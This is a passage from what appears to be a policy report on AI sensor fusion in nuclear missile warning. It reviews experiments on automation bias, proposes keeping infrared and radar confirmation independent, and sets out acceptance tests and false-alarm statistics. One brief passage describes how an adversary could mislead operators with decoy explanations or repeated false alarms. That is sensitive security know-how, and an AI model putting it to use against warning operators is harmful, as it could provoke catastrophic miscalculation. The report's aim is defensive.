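| Could the silent radar have detected it? | Officers can check the radar's coverage, its condition and the time since launch | Officers do not know that a radar was silent |
| Does the sensor site agree? | They can call the satellite control station and the radar site | They first have to work out which sites supplied data |
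| Does the pattern make sense as an attack? | They can examine the number of missiles, the launch points and the order of detections | The score contains none of these |
| Does the event match an announced launch? | They can compare the place and time | They have no place or time to compare |

The radar's silence is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have detected the missile. In the earlier example, silence from a radar that detects 90 percent of attacks divided the odds of an attack by ten, assuming that the radar covered the missile's path. If the officers think there was only an even chance of coverage, they should expect silence in 55 percent of attacks, so odds of one to 1,000 fall only to about one to 1,800. Four minutes after an ICBM launch, the missile is probably still below the radar's view, so silence should hardly change the odds. A yellow coverage rating leaves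 the officers unsure whether the radar could have detected the missile, so they need to ask about the particular launch point and minute.

The officers who have only the score could telephone the six radar sites and the satellite control station. Even if they had time for seven calls, they might not know how to adjust the score for the answers. Suppose a radar site replies that it searched the right area and found nothing. The officers could then divide the score's odds of 100 to 1 by ten. That would be correct if the software had not yet received the radar's result, but if it had, they would be counting that result twice.

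A score may also hide events that the software ranked lower. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this problem in targeting, where AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any alternatives. In a warning conference, the missing alternative might be a space launch from a nearby site.

### Several officers reading one display

Agreement among several experienced officers adds no evidence for a warning if they all rely on the same score, though it can look like corroboration. Their opinions may differ because some are more cautious than others, but that is not evidence of whether a missile is in flight.

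Suppose each of four duty officers has a one in ten chance of accepting a false score. If they made their mistakes independently, all four would accept it once in 10,000 times. But a display that convinces one officer will probably convince the others for the same reason, so the chance that all four accept it could be close to one in ten. If every command post received the same fused result, the displays would also agree with each other, whereas in June 1980 they disagreed.

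Sharing an AI system may also make people reason alike. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described in Defense One (2026), large language models can homogenise their users' thinking and marginalise other reasoning strategies. This is only indirect evidence about warning displays, but it would apply more directly if the officers on a conference all asked the same assistant to explain the score.

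Officers can still contribute information that did not come from the display. One may know of an announced satellite launch or missile test, and another may know of a new confrontation between two governments. A third can call a sensor site and ask what its own screen shows. If the fusion software directed the radar's search, the caller should also ask whether the site would have classified the echo as a missile without the infrared cue.

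Outside knowledge can also mislead, as it did at Pearl Harbor, a case Nuño and Standley recount in War on the Rocks. On 7 December 1941 two privates using radar detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact to headquarters, which replied that the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The Japanese attack began within minutes. Headquarters had a plausible explanation but apparently did not compare it with the size of the formation. Similarly, an announced launch explains a warning only if its place, time and direction match those in the warning.

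Nuño and Standley warn that an enemy could exploit this readiness to accept harmless explanations, for example by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. The enemy could also cause repeated false alarms beforehand so that operators hesitate during a real attack.

### Experiments on following automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. The same person can show both, and air defence has examples of each. In 2003, three people died in two accidents after failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries, whose crews normally left the automated settings in control. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What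 is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment on national security decisions. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was correct or incorrect at random, and participants could change their answers.

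They did so in 23 percent of cases. People with little or no background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

These percentages count all changed answers, including some changes that were right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Officers trained to read infrared and radar reports should depend less on advice, and the experiment supports this to some extent. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

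In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. After adjustment for factors such as practice scores and AI background, the cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the civilians 18.2 percent. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference but do not claim to prove it. The civilians had taken part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

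The estimates come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds because one of the identifying features was hidden. Officers who receive only a fused score are worse off than participants in those harder rounds, since they have no picture at all. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore apply better to a conference that receives separate reports than to one that receives only a fused score.

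People in the same experiment rejected good advice, though probably less often than reported. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. But their analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, about as many as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so the rejections seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

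A rough correction assumes that the cadets' own answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice. About half of the 516 rounds would have had correct advice, which could then have corrected about 60 wrong answers. The cadets seem to have accepted it for only about half of those. They would also have given up a correct answer for wrong advice about one time in ten. Rejecting good advice would still be the more common error.

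Israeli personnel also tended to distrust automated advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of an AI system that the military had used for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 participants produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

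The stakes are higher in nuclear warning, so officers might be even more sceptical. But a person who rejects a recommended strike is usually being cautious, whereas an officer who rejects a true warning may let bombers be destroyed on the ground. Participants may also have been more careful because they were being studied. One commenter on the Schneier page contrasts the result with reports that operators in Gaza approved suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, so they are weak evidence against the experiments.

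Research on attitudes has included more senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied what shapes military trust in AI for strategic decisions. The participants were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, according to the conference abstract *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025). According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of such research, some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. Officers' survey answers about AI may not match what they do with six minutes left.

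None of the aircraft experiments tested a group on a conference call. They also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. These could be the most serious errors in missile warning, because a conference might never meet about an attack that the software had classified as harmless.

### Whether explanations and confidence labels help

In the Israeli experiments, adding explanations made participants less averse to the recommendations and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Greater acceptance helps only when the recommendation is right. A commenter on the Schneier page describes the explanations in the second experiment as three pieces of source data. If so, participants had something like the separate reports in the first conference, which they could assess for themselves.

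Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question automated results and verify them independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The time and position of each sensor's detection would give a conference something to verify, unlike an explanation such as "the track resembles a missile."

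The evidence on confidence labels is less encouraging. In the aircraft experiments, half the advice was described as coming from a source that had undergone extensive testing and training, and half as coming from a source still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with the first label and 4.6 percent with the second. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages. The young civilians made almost no distinction between the labels.

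Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was correct separately from its label, so sources labelled well-tested were right no more often than the others. The label made cadets more willing to follow wrong advice as well as right advice. The researchers interpret the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning that their trust matched the evidence of reliability, which is fair given the information the cadets had. A percentage on a warning display might have the same effect as the label if nobody had checked it against real events, although these experiments tested only verbal descriptions.

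A good record can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People could therefore come to trust software because it had sorted thousands of harmless infrared tracks correctly, even though that record wouldn't show whether it could recognize a rare, convincing false attack.

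### The case for a fused display

Comparing separate reports takes attention that crews may not have. Space Systems Command puts the number of potential missile events at 6,500 a month, or about nine an hour. Nearly all are false. A tired operator who compares infrared and radar data for each one may overlook a disagreement that software would flag every time. In a large raid, matching dozens of tracks by hand might be impossible.

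Fusion could also improve the warning itself. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning. Horowitz and Kahn provide some experimental support for using AI advice. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with the least AI background made the right decision after AI advice about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70 percent of the time.

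A rule that requires sensors to agree misses more real events. Nuño and Standley report that insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome" in the system that detects nuclear explosions, and that the military must buy more sensors to compensate. A fused display could alert officers when one sensor makes a strong detection that such a rule would suppress.

*Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, concludes that new technologies could improve or degrade leaders' ability to tell real alarms from false ones, and could change how long they have to deliberate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over judgment when they shouldn't. Both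 effects are plausible in a warning centre, and which is stronger probably depends on whether officers can still see the separate reports. Reducing workload is a good reason to let software match tracks and flag conflicts, but it does not justify withholding the infrared and radar reports from a conference discussing a single event.

### Questions to ask before reporting high confidence

These questions need not delay reversible steps, and the conference can continue with a low-confidence assessment while it asks them.

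1. Which kinds of sensor detected this event, and when? A score of 99 percent can come from infrared data alone, while high confidence in Marsh's account required more than one family of sensors.
2. Could the silent sensor have detected a missile from this launch point by now? In the example, silence lowered the odds tenfold when the radar had coverage, but by less than half when coverage was an even chance.
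3. What does each site's own display show? The cadets resisted most wrong advice when they could check it against a picture, and a call to the site gives officers something comparable to check.
4. Do the number, place, time and direction fit an attack, or an announced launch? At Pearl Harbor, headquarters accepted a harmless explanation for a correct radar report. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct identification of a civilian aircraft.
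5. Who has information that did not come from the shared display? Four officers who have read the same score have one piece of evidence between them.
6. What tests support the score's stated reliability, and did they include events like this one? Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when its source was supposedly well tested, although it was no more accurate.

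## Specifying and testing fusion that keeps confirmation independent

Officers can answer those six questions only if the fusion system has kept each sensor's report and status. The buyer must require this in the specification and check it before accepting the system, because officers in a conference cannot recover a report that the software never stored. The buyer must also decide whether officers may treat the system's output as confirmation or use it only to search.

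### Fusion for searching and fusion for confirming

Fusion that helps operators search may use any data that improves the search. It can point the radar at a patch of sky, rank faint tracks and flag events on which the sensors disagree. Its mistakes waste some attention, but nobody treats the output as a second report, so the sensors need not be independent.

If the fusion system's output is to count as confirmation, neither the radar report nor the infrared report may depend on the other sensor's data. A satellite report may still tell the radar where to look, as long as it does not change how the radar's software classifies an echo. The radar report should then record that a cue directed the search.

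Cueing within one sensor family does not raise this difficulty. *SBIRS High*, a fiscal 2016 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes planned software that would automatically cue the staring sensors on SBIRS satellites to improve tracking and impact predictions. Officers would still need radar to confirm the resulting infrared report.

One product can do both jobs if it keeps the two outputs separate. The contract should list the decisions each output may support, and the screen should label a search score as such.

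### Design requirements and their costs

The first requirement is separate models and training data, because no later safeguard can remove a mistake that both programs have learned. Neither the infrared nor the radar developers should use the other sensor's detections as labels. Both can use launch notices and the catalogue of orbiting objects, which do not depend on the other sensor's classification of the event. Where they need simulated attacks, they should use different simulators. This separation means that the buyer pays for two programs, the developers have fewer labelled examples, and neither program can learn patterns that appear only in the combined data.

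Each program then needs a declared threshold, the strength of evidence at which it reports an attack. According to Hayes, Strategic Command in 2011 kept strict control of the warning architecture and procedures, partly through configuration control boards. A threshold hidden in a network's weights could fall outside that control, since retraining might move it without anyone proposing a change. Because a threshold gives only a yes or no, it discards the strength of the evidence, and a fixed one may suit quiet conditions better than a solar storm. The buyer can allow a second setting for such periods if the display shows which one is in use.

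A simple program outside the learned models should then apply the rule that both kinds of sensor must agree. This gate checks that both reports indicate an attack and that their launch points, times and impact areas match within declared limits. It has no learned parameters, so reviewers can read every line.

The limits determine how many real attacks the gate fails to confirm. Suppose each sensor's estimate of the launch point has a standard error of 10 km in each direction. The difference between the estimates then has a standard error of about 14 km in each direction, and a limit of 35 km accepts 95 percent of true pairs. If each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks, the gate confirms about 86 percent of attacks (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Accepting 99 percent of true pairs requires a limit of 43 km, which enlarges the matching area by 54 percent, so unrelated false alarms would match about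 54 percent more often.

The conference should also receive each sensor's original, unaltered report by a route that bypasses the fusion software. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that traced each message through preparation to check that the output matched the input, according to Hart and Goldwater. A fusion system could run the same check on the sensor reports. The extra route costs money and takes up screen space, and officers need training to read the separate reports. To limit the load, the system can send these reports only for events that reach a conference.

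Finally, the display needs an "unconfirmed" state that distinguishes three situations: the radar has not had time to detect the missile, it is unavailable or has no coverage, or it has searched the right area and found nothing. Most real warnings would start as unconfirmed, so crews might come to ignore the label.

The system must also track each sensor's condition continuously. The 2011 rule for theatre warning units required them to report immediately any outage that lasted, or was likely to last, more than two minutes. Two minutes is a sixth of a submarine-launched missile's 12-minute flight, so a fusion display needs a faster status signal.

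### Acceptance tests

Testers should run these tests on equipment that cannot send data to the operational system. NORAD's off-site facility was electrically as well as physically separate from the live system, according to Hart and Goldwater. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists the facility as one of the remedies.

| Test | Procedure | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
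| Remove one sensor | Cut the radar feed during an infrared detection | "Unconfirmed, radar unavailable", with the infrared report unchanged | A confirmed warning, or a radar track that continues without radar data |
| A true "nothing seen" | Replace the radar data with a recording of a working radar searching empty sky | "Unconfirmed, radar found nothing", however strong the infrared signal | A radar detection that appears as the infrared signal gets stronger |
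| Reports from different events | Play infrared data from one launch with radar data from another | Two events, each with one sensor | One confirmed event |
| Fault in shared processing | Corrupt a component that handles both reports | An alarm, or a visible mismatch with the untouched reports | Two false reports that agree |

The test needs a real radar recording of empty sky rather than a blank feed, because real radar data contain noise and stray echoes that a badly trained program might classify as a missile when the infrared signal is strong. Testers should therefore replay the recording with infrared signals of every strength, including some stronger than any in the training data.

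Testers can make the test with different events much more sensitive by playing one radar recording with a hundred different infrared recordings and comparing the radar reports. If the radar program is separate, all hundred reports will be identical. Even a small change in its confidence shows that infrared data are reaching it, even if the final decision stays the same. Testers also need true pairs, because a gate that never matched anything would pass every test in the table.

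Tests of the shared fault can start with the links that carry the reports. In 2011 the warning system sent event data over a fast path and a slower one built to survive an attack, and a communications processor then removed the duplicates. A tester should disable that step so that the same infrared report arrives twice. The gate must not accept the second copy as another sensor's report. Other useful faults include a wrong clock, a corrupted map of launch areas and simulated data without their test label.

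Testers should repeat every test after each software update, even if the update is supposed to affect only one sensor. This could mean frequent testing, because Space Operations Command says in an announcement that the FORGE ground system's design allows continuous delivery of new capabilities. It also says there that one unit, Mission Delta 4, operates both the infrared satellites and the ground radars. Updating the software for the two kinds of sensor on different dates would keep one unchanged program in service if an update went wrong.

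A fixed set of recordings makes repeated tests comparable, but the developers must not train on it. An independent tester should keep it from them and add new false alarms as they occur. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says the office will work with companies to embed diagnostics in software. If those diagnostics recorded each sensor's report separately, testers could collect suitable cases during normal operation.

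When a system fails a test, the buyer should withhold acceptance. GAO recommended this for an earlier Air Force system, whose first unit had known deficiencies. GAO wanted the contractor to correct them and then complete continuous, end-to-end qualification testing.

### How many false alarms the buyer needs

The tests in the table check for particular links between the sensors. Estimating the common-cause share, which also includes links that nobody thought to test, requires counting false alarms that actually occurred. Each trial is a false alarm on one sensor while the other was working and could have observed the supposed missile. The tester records whether the other sensor also gave a false report.

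If the common-cause share is *c*, the chance of seeing no shared failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *c* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *c*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *c* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the share is below 0.1 percent, a buyer therefore needs about 3,000 false alarms without a shared failure. The table converts the counts into years at 255 a year, the number of display conferences on possible threats in 1983. The rate is only illustrative, since not all of those conferences concerned a false alarm on one sensor.

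| Share to rule out | Alarms needed with no shared failure | Years at 255 a year | Alarms needed with one shared failure | Years at 255 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 1.2 | 474 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 12 | 4,744 | 19 |
| 0.005% or more | 60,000 | 235 | 94,900 | 372 |

At the 1979 rate of 78 conferences a year, 3,000 alarms would take 38 years to accumulate. In Marsh's model, common causes add as much risk as chance coincidences at a share of 0.005 percent, which is too small to test on either figure.

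Potential missile events are far more common. There are now 6,500 a month, nearly all false, so 3,000 would accumulate in two weeks. Most are weak tracks, which cannot substitute for convincing false attacks, but testers can use them to find common problems early. They should report results separately for weak and strong alarms, because a share that rises with alarm strength would be a bad sign.

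The trials must also be independent. If false alarms come in groups of ten and each group has one cause, 3,000 alarms amount to only 300 trials, enough to rule out a share of 1 percent or more. A long solar storm could produce many of the alarms in a test but add very little evidence.

A system whose true share is 0.02 percent, a fifth of the permitted level, still has a 45 percent chance of failing this test by producing at least one shared failure in 3,000 alarms. The buyer should decide in advance how to respond to a failure, because extending the test to 4,744 alarms only after one occurs raises the chance of accepting a system whose share is exactly 0.1 percent from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

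The same count limits how much weight the software may give to a radar report. If the radar gives no false report during *n* infrared false alarms, the chance that it will give one during the next is below about 3/*n*, whether from a common cause or by coincidence. For a radar that detects 95 percent of attacks, this record supports a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ (3/*n*), or about 0.32*n*. That is 950 after 3,000 false alarms and 81 after 255. The specification can cap the software's likelihood ratio at the value the record supports. A similar cap on the infrared program would have prevented the ratio of a billion that produced a score of 99 percent without radar support.

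### What simulation can add

In the summer of 2016 the Air Force ran new software for the SBIRS infrared ground system in parallel with the old system for about 11 weeks. According to DOT&E, the testers combined real events, recordings of earlier events and accredited simulations of satellite data.

Simulation can compress time. SpaceNews quoted Lt. Col. Ryan Umstattd, who led certification of the first geostationary SBIRS satellite, as saying that testers had fit nearly ten years of simulated use into two months. Simulation also lets testers repeat an event exactly while changing one input, which the tests in the earlier table require. Real launches do not allow this, because testers cannot fly the same missile repeatedly over different infrared backgrounds.

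Simulated false alarms cannot replace real ones in the 3/*n* calculation, because a simulator contains only the causes that its designers included. Suppose it contains the causes of 99 percent of real false alarms, and a million simulated alarms produce no shared failure. All of the remaining 1 percent could still be shared failures, so the upper limit on the proportion of shared failures stays at about 1 percent. To show that the simulator omits the causes of fewer than one real alarm in 1,000, testers would have to examine about 3,000 real alarms, the same number as before, and find that the simulator includes every cause.

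Official testers have run into this limit with attacks too. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 *SBIRS* reports that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats to the satellites, which would make it harder to judge how the system performed against them. Recordings avoid simulator errors, but they contain no real nuclear attack and only the false alarms that someone saved.

### Practice in nuclear power and aviation

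Civil regulators have dealt with common-cause failure for decades. A US nuclear regulation of 1984, 10 CFR 50.62, covers reactors that fail to shut down automatically when they should. It requires pressurised-water reactors to have backup equipment that differs from the normal shutdown system all the way from the sensor output to the final actuating device, though the backup may use the same sensors. Dual phenomenology, by contrast, requires different sensors, but its published definitions do not cover the processing that follows. A fusion specification should therefore require separation along the whole path from sensor to display.

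The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1993 policy on digital safety systems requires applicants to assess whether a hidden software defect could disable a safety function in all of its redundant channels at once. If it could, they normally have to provide a different way to perform that function, although the commission expanded the policy in 2023 to let them use risk analysis to justify another approach. The policy also normally calls for control-room displays and manual controls that the same defect is unlikely to affect. In missile warning, the unaltered sensor reports would serve this purpose.

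In a reactor, either system can order a shutdown, and an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but usually safe, so diversity mainly protects against a missed emergency. A missile warning needs reports from both kinds of sensor for confirmation, which makes diversity mainly a protection against false warnings. Testers who copied a reactor test plan would therefore also need to look for faults that make both sensors falsely report an attack.

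DO-178C, the aviation software standard that RTCA published in 2011, warns that the protection from dissimilar versions of a program usually cannot be measured, so developers normally treat it as an extra safeguard after verifying each version. ARP4754B, SAE International's 2023 aviation guidance, distinguishes independence between functions, which have different requirements, from independence between items, which are developed separately. Knight and Leveson's students developed their programs separately but from the same requirements. An infrared program that recognises a burning motor and a radar program that recognises a ballistic path can have both kinds of independence.

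In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration added an explicit rule for large aircraft that no single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe. A buyer of warning software could similarly require that no single fault may produce both reports. Reviewers can look for such faults in the design without waiting 12 years for enough false alarms, though they may miss some.

### What is public about ITW/AA certification

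In 2011 an office in Strategic Command certified SBIRS and DSP data for use in ITW/AA, according to Hayes. Public accounts of individual certifications describe operational tests, followed by trial use and then formal approval. They don't describe a test of whether infrared and radar errors are independent.

The first geostationary SBIRS satellite has the fullest public record. In September 2012 operators prepared to send its live data into operational networks for the first time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inching Closer to Real-World Operations*. The fiscal 2012 edition of DOT&E's *SBIRS* says Strategic Command would use the operational test results for its ITW/AA certification. Testers found a deficiency in the two-week test, and the Air Force held a second trial the following spring. The fiscal 2013 edition says Strategic Command certified the satellite and its ground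 systems on 23 August 2013.

DOT&E's summaries cover accuracy, sensitivity and how often the sensor scans each location. They report that the system detected every missile event during the test periods but don't give the number of events. If there were 30, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 10 percent. The summaries contain no false-alarm rate and no comparison with radar.

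The radars were tested and accepted separately. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed* reports that a test squadron completed the first operational test of new radar computers at Beale in May 2019. The Air Force accepted the computers on 6 June, after a 30-day trial. At 255 false alarms a year, a trial of that length would include about 21, enough only to rule out a common-cause share above about 14 percent. The 11-week SBIRS trial of 2016 would have included about 55, for a limit of about 5 percent. Both limits assume that testers recorded the other sensor's response to each false alarm, which neither account mentions.

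The wording of a certificate can also mislead buyers. When Strategic Command certified the first SBIRS sensor in a highly elliptical orbit, SatNews' *SBIRS' Strategic Certification* (2008) reported that the system had shown it could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous" warning data. The system used only infrared, which by itself does not meet the 2022 directive's standard for unambiguous strategic warning. The phrase "certified for ITW/AA" is therefore not enough to show a buyer that a product supplies two independent reports.

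Independence tests may exist in classified documents. DOT&E's full reports on SBIRS are classified. Hayes analysed a copy of SI 534-16 with its ten measures for evaluating theatre warning removed. He thinks the measures include the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology, but a fast second report may still depend on the first. Someone with access to the classified test plans should look for a test of the infrared and radar systems together, since separate tests cannot reveal a fault that affects the pair.

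### Whether separation costs too much

The gate itself adds negligible delay, although developers may object that these requirements slow the warning and lose real attacks. A computer can compare two finished reports in a fraction of a second. Nearly all the waiting is for the missile to rise into the radar's view, and a joint network has no radar data before then either.

The gate does reduce detection, but the effect depends on what officers do with an unconfirmed warning. In the earlier example, the gate confirmed about 86 percent of attacks. In nearly all the others, at least one sensor still reports, so the conference receives that report as an unconfirmed warning and can still take reversible steps. The gate withholds only the "confirmed" label, which might support an irreversible decision.

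Keeping the infrared and radar programs separate also saves some testing. When developers retrain a joint network, its entire false-alarm record describes the old version. If they update only the infrared program, the radar program's record still applies, although testers have to check the pair again.

The objection is strongest when the gate leaves a real attack unconfirmed because it excludes a faint radar track that joint fusion could have used. Jamming or damage to a radar could make such cases common in a war. The system should show the faint track to the conference, marked as below the threshold, so officers can ask the radar site about it.
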